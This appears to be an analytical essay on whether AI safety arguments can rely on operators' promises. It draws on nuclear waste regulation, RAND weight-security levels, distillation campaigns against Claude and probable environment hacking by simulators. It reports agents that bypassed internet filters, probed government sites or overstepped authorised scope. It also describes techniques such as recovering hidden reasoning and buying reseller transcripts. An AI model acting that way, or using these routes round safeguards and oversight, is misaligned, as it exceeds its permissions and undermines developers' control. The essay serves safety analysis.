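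On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government sites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters carried in late September.

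These cases make it more believable that a developer will stop when something goes wrong, even without a binding pledge. They are weaker evidence that it will stop in time, because most of the pauses followed incidents in which agents had already reached systems they should not have accessed. The shelved release is more useful to a safety argument because a test result led the developer to withhold a model from the public, although the account comes from a press report.

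The two companies also gave up unusually little by pausing. They had similar embarrassments in the same few weeks, so neither was falling behind a rival that carried on. In the earlier inequality, C was low and R was high. Nobody has yet seen what either company would do if a bad test result came in without publicity and a six-month delay would lose it the lead. Each company also chose for itself how much to stop, for how long and when to start again.

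### A hundred years of guards

Nuclear waste regulators had to answer the same question over a much longer period. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set standards for burying spent fuel and other long-lived waste, with limits on how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years. A repository's operator can fence, patrol and repair the site, and the EPA had to decide how much of that future work could count towards showing that the site was safe.

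The EPA first proposed to count such "active institutional controls" for a few hundred years. Many commenters on the draft thought that too long, and the EPA cut the period to 100 years, which it had already proposed in 1978. It explained in the Federal Register (1985) that these controls do not appear reliable enough over the very long time the waste stays dangerous. It wanted to rely on the choice of site and the design of the repository to isolate the waste.

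Under the resulting rule, section 191.14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Assurance requirements* (2014), the operator should maintain active controls for as long as is practicable, but an assessment of the repository may not count any contribution from them beyond 100 years after disposal. The repository therefore has to be safe enough without those controls after 100 years, even if everyone expects them to continue. The rule exempts sites licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has comparable rules of its own.

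### Drilling by people who have forgotten

Once the guards have gone, someone may drill into the waste while looking for oil or minerals. Markers, archives and government ownership of the land, which the EPA calls "passive institutional controls", might deter them. The EPA accepted that these controls could make intrusion less likely, but never that they could rule it out, because drilling crews sometimes enter places they would have avoided if they had read the existing records.

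The EPA allowed credit for markers and records partly because it worried that a stricter rule might exclude salt formations and push the waste into worse rock. Salt isolates waste from flowing water very well, but it is easy to mine and often lies near other resources, so it might be ruled out if every assessment had to assume that future people knew nothing about the site. The EPA also reasoned that drilling to that depth takes an organised effort, and that people who organise one are more likely to come across a warning than somebody digging a ditch.

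The EPA limited how severe an intrusion the assessment of a nuclear waste repository has to consider. Its non-binding guidance, now *Appendix C to Part 191* of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats the worst case as occasional exploratory drilling by people who soon notice that something is wrong. The assessment need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years near sedimentary rock, or three elsewhere. The EPA accepted that worse intrusions are conceivable, but thought it more productive to study those that a better site or design could guard against.

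If 30 boreholes are expected at a repository of one square kilometre over 10,000 years, spread evenly, 0.3 would fall in the first century. Guarding the site perfectly for 100 years would therefore prevent only 1 per cent of the expected intrusions. The site and its design have to withstand the other 29.7.

### The credit claimed in New Mexico

The EPA applied these rules to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the US Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt layer about 655 metres underground. The department planned a fence, warning signs and patrols, and assumed that they would prevent all intrusion for a century. Members of the public objected that nothing is completely effective for 100 years. The EPA conceded in its *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998) that nobody could be certain the measures would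 prevent every intrusion. It accepted the assumption anyway, because a drilling crew needs permits, money and time to set up, and regular patrols could be expected to notice one.

The department also claimed that its markers and records would make intrusion 99 per cent less likely during the first 700 years. The EPA rejected this claim because the department had not obtained the figure by formally questioning a panel of experts, as the agency expected, and because a figure so close to 100 per cent left too little room for uncertainty at a site in an area where companies look for resources. The agency left open the possibility of a better-supported claim later.

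A rough calculation suggests how demanding the claim was. Suppose markers deter everyone until they fail, and nobody afterwards. To prevent 99 per cent of intrusions over 700 years, they would need an annual chance of failure of about one in 35,000. By the rule of thumb used earlier for staff, we would need about 100,000 years of experience with comparable markers, without a failure, to be 95 per cent confident of that.

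The department had also promised future work. It said it might not settle many details of the markers until up to 100 years after the site closed. The EPA made it a condition of approval that the department submit a schedule for putting up the markers as soon as possible after closure, and show that it could make them.

The EPA has applicants assume that, apart from geology and climate, the future will resemble the present, because it found no acceptable way to predict anything else, including how society will change. This convention keeps the assessment manageable, but it isn't evidence about what people will be doing in the year 9000.

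An AI developer could adopt the two-part rule, keeping its promises for as long as practicable but claiming credit for them only up to a fixed date. However, a model on a company's servers has no barrier that keeps working after staff stop maintaining the filters, as salt does when it closes around buried waste. Either the safety argument or the public's access to the model would therefore have to end on that date, unless somebody extended it.

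Anthropic revises its policy so often that accepting its promises for several years would be generous. The interval between outside checks might be a better limit. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a reviewer could accept its promises until the next report.

### Holding a later management to its word

A promise is more likely to be enforced when someone other than its maker can insist on it. Even a legal duty may need outsiders who can go to court to enforce it. Congress told the EPA to issue its waste standards by 7 January 1984, and the agency missed the deadline. In February 1985 the Natural Resources Defense Council and four other environmental groups sued, and the settlement required the EPA to act by August.

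By that test, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is weak. The companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

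A state law such as Illinois SB 315 applies to the companies it covers whether or not they signed anything, and their boards can't amend it. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but a duty to publish a framework does not by itself stop a company from publishing a weaker one next year. To support the premise "the operator will stop if tests go badly", a statute would have to specify the tests and require the operator to stop, or give somebody the power to order a stop. Legislatures can change their laws and Congress can override state law, but a company can't do either alone.

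| Form of the promise | Who can change it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's board | The company, and staff or customers who leave |
| White House accord | Any signatory, by walking away | Nobody with legal power |
| State law | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it | State authorities and the courts |
| EPA certification of the New Mexico site | The EPA, within limits set by Congress | The EPA, which can suspend or revoke it |

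Outside auditors also differ in how much power they have. Anthropic's policy lets external reviewers publish their disagreements with its risk reports, but gives them no power to stop a model. The policy requires a full public review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Otherwise, the company has to hold an outside review, public or private, only if the trust asks for one. The EPA can promptly suspend its certification of the New Mexico site if public health is at risk, and Congress requires it to recertify the site every five years. An AI auditor with similar powers could order an operator to stop, rather than rely on the operator's promise to do so, provided that the operator doesn't choose, pay and dismiss the auditor.

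An organisation can set up its technology so that a model stops unless someone acts to keep it running. The hypothetical company could build its servers to run a model only with a signed permit that expires after three months, and give an outside body the only key for signing new ones. If the tests go badly or the budget for testing disappears, the outside body issues no new permit and the model stops. This guards well against neglect but less well against a determined board, because the company owns the servers and the board can have engineers rebuild them without the check, though that would take time and many people would notice.

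Money is simpler to put beyond later managers' control. Under a 1982 law, Congress charged nuclear utilities a fee to pay for disposing of their spent fuel, so the funding didn't depend on what each utility's later managers chose to spend. An AI company could likewise place three years' monitoring costs in escrow, with a trustee who may pay the money only to the monitors. That covers the promise to keep paying until the money runs out or the model needs more monitoring than expected.

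Escrow works less well for the promise to pause. The company could deposit a bond and lose it if it kept training after a failed test. In the earlier example, a delay would cost the company $5 billion and the damage to its reputation would cost $1 billion, so it would gain $4 billion by breaking the promise. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone could prove the breach, the bond would have to exceed $8 billion. A penalty also cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so an operator that relies on a promise never to publish them needs controls that block the release.

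## Keeping the model from being released, stolen or copied

Even if the hypothetical company blocks its own release of the model, it could lose control of it in other ways. Its filters, account checks and monitoring protect the public only if everyone has to go through the company to use the model. The safety argument therefore assumes that nobody else has the model. Some published safety cases state part of this assumption openly. Balesni and co-authors (2024), for example, name protection from theft as a condition.

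"Nobody else has this model" combines four assumptions, each about different people:

1. The company does not publish the weights.
2. Nobody steals them.
3. Nobody copies the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.
4. Nobody builds an equivalent independently.

The company decides the first part of the premise for itself but has almost no influence over the fourth, so a reviewer who accepts or rejects the whole premise will be wrong about part of it.

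### The company's own decision to publish

The company publishes the weights by putting the file where anybody can download it. Only the company can decide to do this. If an angry employee uploads the file, that is theft, even though the result is the same. The company knows which managers could approve a release, and its engineers can lock the file so that releasing it requires several people's keys. Under the working definition, the assumption that the company won't publish the weights is enforceable for as long as management wants to enforce it, but management may soon change its mind, as it may about the company's other promises.

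A single breach is permanent, because the company can't recall the copies. If somebody discovers a new danger a year later, the company can change the model on its own servers but not the copies on anyone else's. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) leaves published models out of its advice because securing particular copies has no value once a model is public.

Some developers have given copies of a model only to selected people. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the model has been public ever since. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with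 early access.

Both leaks seem to have begun with people who had received a copy legitimately. Meta knew which researchers it had approved but couldn't stop them from sharing the file, and with enough recipients, at least one is likely to leak it even if nearly all of them are careful. The hypothetical company should therefore word its assumption more strictly, as "we give the weights to nobody outside the company". It then couldn't sell the model to customers who want to run it on their own machines.

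### Five levels of protection from theft

Whether a model is stolen depends on which thieves the company can keep out. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then described five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
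|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of defence |
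| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

A company can't make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. An excellent firewall is no help against an engineer who takes a bribe. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest remaining risks at level 2, because nothing at that level is designed to stop them.

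Limiting how fast data can leave is one way a design can reduce what the operator has to assume. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. That is enough for roughly 250,000 word fragments a second, but a thief would need 23 days to copy the file, or almost six days after compressing the weights to a quarter of their size. The operator then has to assume only that its staff will notice a steady leak in that time, rather than that nobody will ever break in. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly free, while others expected them to fail and to harm legitimate use. Noticing the leak may also be difficult, since most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years.

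The levels come without probabilities, which is awkward for anyone writing a safety argument. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate, but RAND doesn't say whether that means a 60 or a 99 per cent chance. Its scores for individual kinds of attack describe a single operation, and it points out that the chance of success is higher if many operations of the same kind are under way. The experts also agreed less about the stronger attackers. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

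### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters couldn't verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). Neither company disputes the rating in the replies that the Greek news site Protothema summarises. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities.

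Press coverage concentrated on Chinese and other state hackers, but level 3 also covers disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates, so a company slightly below that level may be vulnerable to them.

Anthropic's own admissions are better evidence than two anonymous sources, because the company had an incentive to present its security favourably. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic accepted in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders. The admission about insiders fits its earlier decision to drop them from the threats covered by its third-level security standard. Anthropic also maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that offline monitoring did not yet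 cover all employees or all use of sensitive groups of servers.

The same risk report describes a smaller failure. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took the weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the access had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes. A safety argument that assumes only that nobody steals the weights would miss this case, because the contractors didn't need the weights to use the model without its safeguards.

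Rosen said that better protection, such as isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can reach, would slow the improvement of models. OpenAI had already taken some steps of this kind by July 2025, when Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, described fingerprint locks and a rule that blocked outside connections unless somebody approved them. Nobody could achieve Level 5 in 2024, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an early attempt to turn it into requirements that an AI data centre could meet while remaining productive.

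If a thief shares stolen weights, the theft is as irreversible as publication, so detecting it afterwards is little use. A company can enforce the assumption that nobody steals the weights only against attackers it can keep out. On the evidence of December 2026, even a leading developer shouldn't assume it can keep out a determined state.

### Learning from another model's answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without ever touching its weights. In distillation, a developer sends prompts x₁ to xₙ to a strong "teacher" model and saves its answers y₁ to yₙ. It then adjusts the weights θ of its own "student" model to make this sum as large as possible:

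log P_θ(y₁ | x₁) + log P_θ(y₂ | x₂) + … + log P_θ(yₙ | xₙ).

Each term measures how likely the student is to give the teacher's answer to that prompt. As the sum rises, the student imitates the teacher more closely, including on prompts it hasn't seen. Developers commonly do this with their own models to make a small model that is cheap to run.

A student model learns more if the teacher model shows its reasoning. If the teacher answers "What is 17 × 23?" with only 391, the student learns one fact, but it can start to learn a method if it also sees the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391. Anthropic's Claude models therefore return a summary of their reasoning, with a coded reference to the full version.

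Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of those attempts would still have let more than 120 through, and an attacker needs only one that it can repeat.

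For five of the companies Anthropic gives totals. They cover different lengths of time, so a daily average makes them easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
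| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

These figures measure traffic, not how much ability was transferred. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed them Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, and Zhipu used it mostly to tidy up material it had already collected.

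Only Anthropic can see the logs, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it publishes no replies from them. OpenAI has made similar complaints since early 2025, and Google published its own tracker of such attacks in 2026, but they also compete with the accused companies. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if America tries to constrain Chinese AI models. That warning neither confirms nor denies Anthropic's account of what happened on its servers. It seems safe to accept that large-scale copying takes place. The exact totals, and how much Claude contributed to any particular Chinese model, are harder to judge from outside.

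Most important for a safety argument, Anthropic says its own research shows that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over to the copy while the safeguards do not. If that is right, a company can't prevent this by blocking only answers on dangerous topics. As rud.is explains, Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as its invitation-only model, Mythos 5, but broader filters. Anyone who distils Fable 5 is therefore learning from the restricted model, except on the subjects that the filters block.

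### Conversations for sale

The company could limit how many requests each account may make. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed nearly 30,000 accounts for the same volume. The limit would raise Alibaba's costs, but it would also hinder honest programmers whose tools send hundreds of requests an hour. Banning accounts does not reliably end a campaign either. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

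A rival can also collect a model's conversations without having its own accounts. Many people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, reach Claude through resellers who pass messages back and forth. Some resellers keep the conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose its connection to MiniMax. Martindale suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but calls buying other people's conversations "an elusive vector".

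Copying through a reseller is hard to detect because it doesn't have to involve any unusual activity on the operator's side. Suppose 10,000 programmers each send 50 requests a day through a reseller. Their traffic looks honest because they really do want help with their work. The reseller collects 500,000 exchanges a day, more than Xiaomi's whole campaign in the table. The copying takes place on the reseller's computers, the buyer never contacts the operator, and closing the reseller's accounts doesn't erase what it has already saved.

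Under the working definition, the assumption that nobody will distill the model directly is partly enforceable. The operator can detect and interrupt some distillation, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. The assumption that nobody will train a copy on bought conversations is close to uncontrolled, because the operator often can't identify the seller or the buyer.

Stronger safeguards may also just divert copying to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose protections they judged weaker. So although Anthropic protected Fable, whether Zhipu obtained the skills depended on the weakest safeguards in the industry. Limiting access is more reliable. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't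 use.

### Somebody else builds one

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models with open weights trail the best models by about four months. If that holds, a company that releases the world's most capable model in January should expect that by May anyone can download a model about as good, without filters or account checks. This can happen even if nobody steals or copies anything from the company.

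However, the average lag in general ability is a poor guide to the lag in a particular dangerous ability. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that in June 2026 a new model from Zhipu matched the latest American models at finding security bugs while trailing them on other tasks. The gap relevant to a safety argument that month might therefore have been close to zero for hacking but a year for biology. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with the tests in mind.

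Estimates of this kind can cover only models that people outside the developer can test. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, says Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private. The article also quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who puts America's lead over China at six to nine months. This doesn't contradict Epoch's figure of four months, which compares closed models with open ones. Epoch's figure may also not show how far behind developers of open models would be if they worked independently. If they train on Claude's answers, distillation is part of the reason the gap is only four months.

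The lag could lengthen. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang, the head of DeepSeek, said Chinese AI companies would be short of Huawei's chips for at least three years. OpenAI planned to give its automated research assistant about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. But the lag could shrink, because ideas are harder to protect than files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. An engineer who changes jobs may take four months of a company's lead with them without copying any documents.

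This is a fully uncontrolled assumption, because the company can't identify everyone who might build an equivalent model and has no right to stop most of them. Governments can slow some of them down by restricting chips, but that mostly delays an equivalent model rather than preventing it. An equivalent available without safeguards is a problem, though a rival's closed model of equal ability may not matter much if its safeguards are as good.

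### What the company may write in its safety case

Suppose the hypothetical company has reached level 3 and offers its model to the public. It could then support claims like these.

| Assumption | What the company may claim | Against whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | It has given the weights to nobody outside, and a release needs five people's keys | Its own managers, acting in haste or without agreement | Until the next outside review |
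| No theft | An outside team, with help from an insider, tried to take the weights and failed | Amateurs, most criminals and most lone insiders, but not states | Until the next such test, within a year |
| No distillation | It finds and closes accounts that collect answers in bulk | Customers working alone, but not rival developers or resellers | No fixed period: from the first day of public access, it should assume that copying has begun |
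| No independent equivalent | It knows of no unprotected model with the same dangerous ability | Nobody, since this is an observation and not a defence | About four months at best, with a fresh check whenever a strong open model appears |

How much these claims are worth depends on the conclusion they have to support. Take some invented chances of failure within a year: 0.5 per cent for publication, 5 per cent for theft, 30 per cent for distillation and 80 per cent for an independent equivalent. If they were independent, the chance that all four assumptions held would be

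0.995 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.2,

or about 13 per cent. Cutting the risk of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it only to 14. If the company claims merely that nobody outside will run its own weights, only the first two factors count, and the same improvement takes the figure from about 95 to 98.5 per cent. Better locks do a great deal for the narrow claim and almost nothing for the broad one.

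Theft matters even if everybody will soon have an equivalent model. A thief who takes the weights on the day of release has the ability four months before the public does, and during those months banks and hospitals may still be repairing the flaws that the model can find. Each new model creates another such gap. Security delays access to any one model, and the safety argument should say what somebody will do with that time.

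### Arguing as if the weights were already public

A developer can remove all four assumptions by planning to release the weights and arguing for safety on that basis. Such an argument doesn't depend on security, employees' loyalty or rivals' restraint, and it still holds if the board changes. It meets Kerckhoffs' requirement that the system can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Outsiders can also test the model that everybody uses instead of trusting the developer's account of it. If an unprotected equivalent is only four months away, a developer that keeps its weights secret gives up these advantages for a fairly short delay.

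In exchange, the developer has to show that the model is safe in anyone's hands. Filters and account checks give no protection, and refusals give very little, since a user can train them away. The user also has unlimited attempts and can later add tools that don't exist yet. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on Clymer and colleagues' inability argument, that the model is too weak to be dangerous. To support that argument, it has to test the model as the worst user it can imagine would, by removing the refusals, training the model on dangerous material and having experts try to do harm with it. It also has to leave a margin for improvements made after the release, because it can't withdraw the model if the margin is too small.

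Many models would pass such a test, and keeping them secret protects profits more than it protects the public. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software would probably fail the test. RAND similarly holds that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

A company that means to keep its weights private should run the same test, because the result tells it how much protection it needs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.05 per cent while the weights are private and 10 per cent if they leak, and the company has promised to stay below 0.1 per cent. If q is the chance of a leak, it needs

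0.0005 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q ≤ 0.001,

which means that q can be no more than about 0.5 per cent. If the company can bring the risk after a leak down to 1 per cent, for instance by leaving the most dangerous subjects out of the training data, it can tolerate a q of about 5 per cent. A company at level 3 has no basis for claiming either figure against a capable state.

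## Whether anyone simulates the system

The assumption that nobody simulates the model is plainly uncontrolled. A thief has to reach the company's servers, and a rival that distils the model has to collect its answers, but somebody who simulates it might never contact the company. They would need a great deal of computing power and a good guess about what the model and its surroundings are like. They could live a million years from now, or in a galaxy too distant for any message to arrive.

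A computer in another galaxy can't switch off the company's filters, but it may matter to a safety argument because of what the model believes. A very capable AI might wonder who is running it, decide that it is probably one of many simulated copies, and begin to serve whoever runs the simulation. Probable environment hacking means changing an AI's behaviour in this way, by giving it reason to believe it is probably inside a simulation.

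### From keystrokes to a simulator

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article from a reference site, starts with an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want. The AI receives keystrokes, infers that a person typed them, builds up a picture of that person and acts on what the person seems to have meant. The attraction of this design is that the AI can see past a typing error or a badly worded order. But it acts on its belief about what caused the keystrokes, which somebody might be able to change. The attack goes like this:

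1. A distant superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, wants to influence what happens on and around Earth.
2. It runs a large number of AIs that resemble the one on Earth and gives them the same kinds of input.
3. The AI on Earth works out that this is probably happening. It can't tell from the inside whether it is the original, and the copies greatly outnumber the original, so it concludes that it is probably a copy.
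4. If it is a copy, the superintelligence is the real source of its keystrokes. "What my programmers want" now means whatever the superintelligence has decided it should mean.
5. The AI acts on that. Inside the simulations this changes little, but the original reasons in the same way and does the same thing on Earth.

The superintelligence spends computing power on some simulations and gains control of everything the AI on Earth would ever control. No signal has to travel between the superintelligence and the AI. Arbital points out that the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so the superintelligence would prefer not to run the simulations, as long as the AI still believed in them.

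Even if nobody simulates the company's model, that fact could give the company no protection. The safety argument requires that the model not act on a belief that somebody is simulating it.

Arbital gives three conditions under which it expects the attack to succeed by default:

- The AI treats itself as part of the world it is reasoning about, and asks what in that world causes its inputs.
- The AI thinks that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens near Earth and use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory chooses as if it were settling the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in another mind's prediction of it. It can then see a reason to run simulations for the sake of an AI that it will never contact.
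- The AI's goals refer to its surroundings in such a way that a change in its beliefs about them redirects what it does.

Two of the three conditions are about design. Only the condition about superintelligences involves anyone outside the company, and even that one is about what the AI thinks of them.

### A defence that became an attack

Rolf Nelson first proposed using simulations in this way in 2007, on the online discussion list SL4, as a defence against hostile AI. A friendly AI might one day simulate hostile ones, so a hostile AI in the real world would have to consider that it might be in "a simulation that was designed to deter un-friendly behavior". Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) calls this a possible last line of defence and lists ways it could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its reasoning might differ too much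 from ideal probability theory.

Critics also objected that a hostile AI could alter itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it no longer understood such threats. Anyone who simulated it would see this and have no reason to make the threat. Others later reworked the proposal as a bargain between friendly and hostile AIs.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the same mechanism as a security problem, with the AI on Earth as the victim. Arbital's article at first called it "Christiano's hack". Christiano asked for a different name because he thought several people had seen the problem before him, and because the association would probably hurt him.

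### One per cent or 99.99 per cent

The AI's confidence that it is a copy depends on how it reasons about its own place in the world. For example, it might give 1 per cent credence to a world where a simulator runs a million copies of it alongside the original, and 99 per cent to a world where only the original exists.

The self-indication assumption, a rule from the philosophy of probability, weights each possible world by how many observers it contains who have the AI's evidence. Being a copy then gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. Being the original gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1, or 1. The chance of being a copy is

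10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 99.99 per cent.

The rival self-sampling assumption leaves the AI's credence in each world as it was, and counts observers only within a world. The chance of being a copy is then

0.01 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 1 per cent.

| Credence that the simulator exists | Chance of being a copy, by self-indication | Chance of being a copy, by self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | One in a billion |
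| One in a million | 50% | One in a million |
| 1% | 99.99% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.9998% | 50% |

Under self-indication, a simulator can make up for the AI's scepticism by running more copies. If the AI's credence that the simulator exists is one in a billion, a million copies would make it only about 0.1 per cent sure that it is simulated, but a trillion would make it 99.9 per cent sure. The AI ought to find a simulator with a trillion copies less believable than one with a million. But unless its credence falls as fast as the number of copies rises, the larger number will still make it more confident that it is simulated.

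Self-sampling gives better protection, but only while the AI has no other reason to believe in the simulator. Even a 1 per cent chance of being in a simulation may be enough to make the AI obey the simulator if the rewards are large. At that probability, an AI that multiplies probabilities by payoffs will obey once the reward is more than 99 times what it would lose by obeying in the real world.

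The company controls neither part of this calculation. It can't limit how many copies a stranger runs. It could in principle choose the rule, but a company that trains a model on text and rewards has no setting for it. The model may be able to explain both rules without following either consistently. Making the model follow one rule would take a special design and some way to check that the model still followed it after becoming more capable.

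The people around the AI may also have good reason to disagree with it. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a hypothetical farmer who asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence a powerful AI. The AI agrees that this would be a good point if he existed. But simulating only the AI and its inputs takes much less computation, so the AI thinks it is probably in a simulation of that kind, where the farmer is just a few words on its input channel. The farmer knows that he exists but cannot prove it to the AI.

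### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the problem in comments on Arbital. Christiano's *We can imagine two regimes* (2015) distinguishes a weak form of it from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people can limit the total damage by correcting those errors. Christiano still considers this a very hard requirement, because the error can occur in every prediction system at once and lasts until a person intervenes.

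In the strong form, the AI is perhaps 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agrees that this would be dire, but he calls it a failure of learning. He hopes that the AI would generalize from its errors after wrongly expecting a hundred times to turn out to be in a simulation.

An ideal learner that is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation gives that belief odds of about 100,000 to one. Assume that it acts on the belief only when it thinks the simulator will more likely than not intervene at the very next step. Each time nothing happens, it can rule out every simulation in which the simulator should have intervened. Those simulations make up over half of its total credence, so it can make this mistake at most 16 times.

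That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the first mistake could be irreversible. A simulator also has no reason to interfere in minor matters. It can give every copy of the AI an ordinary history and intervene only after one important decision. Until then, the simulations look exactly like the real world, so the AI can't learn from experience whether it is in one.

Yudkowsky doubts that the AI is making an error. Simulating an early AI would take very few of a superintelligence's resources. If the AI gives in only when it correctly predicts that millions of copies exist, he expects somebody to create them. A method that removes false beliefs would then leave the AI's belief in the copies intact, because it would be true. He wants a solution that still works if a distant superintelligence really is running a million copies that the AI can't tell from itself.

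Christiano replies that it is a mistake to treat all observers as equally likely to be oneself, and that calling the resulting belief true or false takes too much philosophy for granted. He points to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable way of predicting its inputs. Some quite simple predictors reject the simulation argument, which stops AIXI from becoming absurdly confident in it. But he leaves open whether AIXI's confidence would be 50 per cent or 99.999 per cent, and the higher figure would not reassure a company. He also says that existing techniques probably wouldn't produce extreme confidence in the argument either.

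Part of the disagreement goes away when we ask which AI the company is responsible for. If an AI has a million copies, "I am a copy" is true for each copy and false for the original. The original and the copies all have the same evidence, so no method of learning can make every one of them right. The company needs only the original to behave well. Christiano may have the better guess about what the AI will conclude, but Yudkowsky has the better standard for a safety argument because it doesn't depend on such a guess.

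### Whether it is worth the effort

Christiano doesn't think researchers should concentrate on this problem yet. He approves of thinking about strange failures, but sympathises with those who find this one a distraction while more ordinary and pressing problems remain. In the Arbital discussion he says he is much more optimistic that straightforward strategies will prevent it. He also notes that the weak form requires much the same work from engineers as several less exotic problems, so progress on those should help with this one too.

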